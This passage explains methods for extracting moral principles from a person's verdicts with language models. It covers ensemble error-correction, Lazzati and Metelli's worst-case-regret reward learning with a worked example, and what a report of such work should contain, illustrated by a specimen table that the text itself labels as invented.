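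Reconciliation can't correct a mistake that all the models share. A second method, local patching, looks for a model's consistent errors on cases similar to the new one. Used alone, it reduced accuracy on all four datasets, by 0.5% to 4.2%, though Haghighat and colleagues suspect they compared each case with too few similar cases.

For moral principles, the known answers would have to be more verdicts from the person, including some on cases where the rivals disagree. Those verdicts might be enough to choose between the rivals without reconciliation. If they aren't, reconciliation gives us a patched set of predictions, which we would still have to turn into a principle. A report should therefore describe the disagreement both before and after reconciliation.

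The third method, outlier correction, seems risky in ethics. It changes a known answer when the models, on average, predict a different one with high confidence. A verdict that none of our principle sets can reproduce may be a mistake, but it may also be the best evidence that we have missed a consideration.

### Acting when we have no probabilities

Sometimes we know which reward functions fit the data but have no probabilities for them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) write in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most existing methods then pick an arbitrary reward function that fits and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli instead propose choosing the output whose greatest possible loss, over all the reward functions that fit, is smallest. When the task is to choose a policy, the loss is the regret, so this rule minimises the worst-case regret.

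Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the narrower question of how much more someone values one policy than another. It finds the largest and smallest differences that fit the data and returns the midpoint, so its error is at most half the distance between the two. With enough data, Rob-ReL is very likely to come within any chosen margin of the best achievable worst-case error, and the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

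They illustrate it with a simulated person, Alice, who prefers some objects on a three-lane road to others. The algorithm received six pieces of information about her preferences and had to estimate how much more she valued always steering right than always steering left. The possible answers ran from −0.62 to 1.02, so it returned the midpoint, 0.20, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary reward function could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The true value was 0.39. But the range includes zero, so the information doesn't show which policy Alice prefers. The range is probably the most useful output here, because it shows that we need to ask her more questions.

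The guarantee holds only if the true reward function is among those considered, and one mistaken answer from Alice could exclude it. The other rules have the same limit. Suppose a person follows principle D, which forbids lying to one's own children for any reason. A, B and C all permit a parent to calm a child with a lie during a dangerous evacuation, if the child would later accept it. Because A, B and C agree, all five rules recommend the lie.

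### What to report

Because the rules can give different answers, someone who publishes extracted principles should give readers enough information to apply a different one. An honest report contains at least:

- the verdicts and how the researchers chose the cases
- the extractor and reader model, with their versions and prompts
- the number of runs
- the rival sets found, with their fit
- the cases on which the rivals differ
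- the criterion used to break ties
- the range of cases for which the researchers claim the principles hold

Here is a short specimen, in which every detail is invented:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Verdicts | 80 from one adult: 60 on cases drawn at random from a public collection, 20 on cases chosen to separate A, B and C |
| Models | Extractors: Models P, Q and R. Reader: Model S, which agrees with itself on 97% of cases and matches 68% of the verdicts when given no principles. Versions and prompts attached. |
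| Runs | 30 (ten per extractor), plus 20 with shuffled verdicts. B appeared in 14 of the 30 and 3 of the 20, C in 9 and 2. |
| Rival sets | B and C each fit 75 verdicts. A fits 64, outside the margin of four verdicts set in advance. We considered only single principles of up to 30 words. |
| Differences | On 400 new cases from the same collection, both permit 130, only B permits 14, only C permits 30 and both forbid 226 (agreement 89%, kappa 0.77). All 44 disputed cases attached. |
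| Tie-breaking | Shorter wording, chosen before the first run, which selects B. On the eight verdicts that separate B from C, the person sided with each four times. |
| Range | Lies and broken promises between adults that affect fewer than 20 people. No claim about children, governments or larger numbers. |
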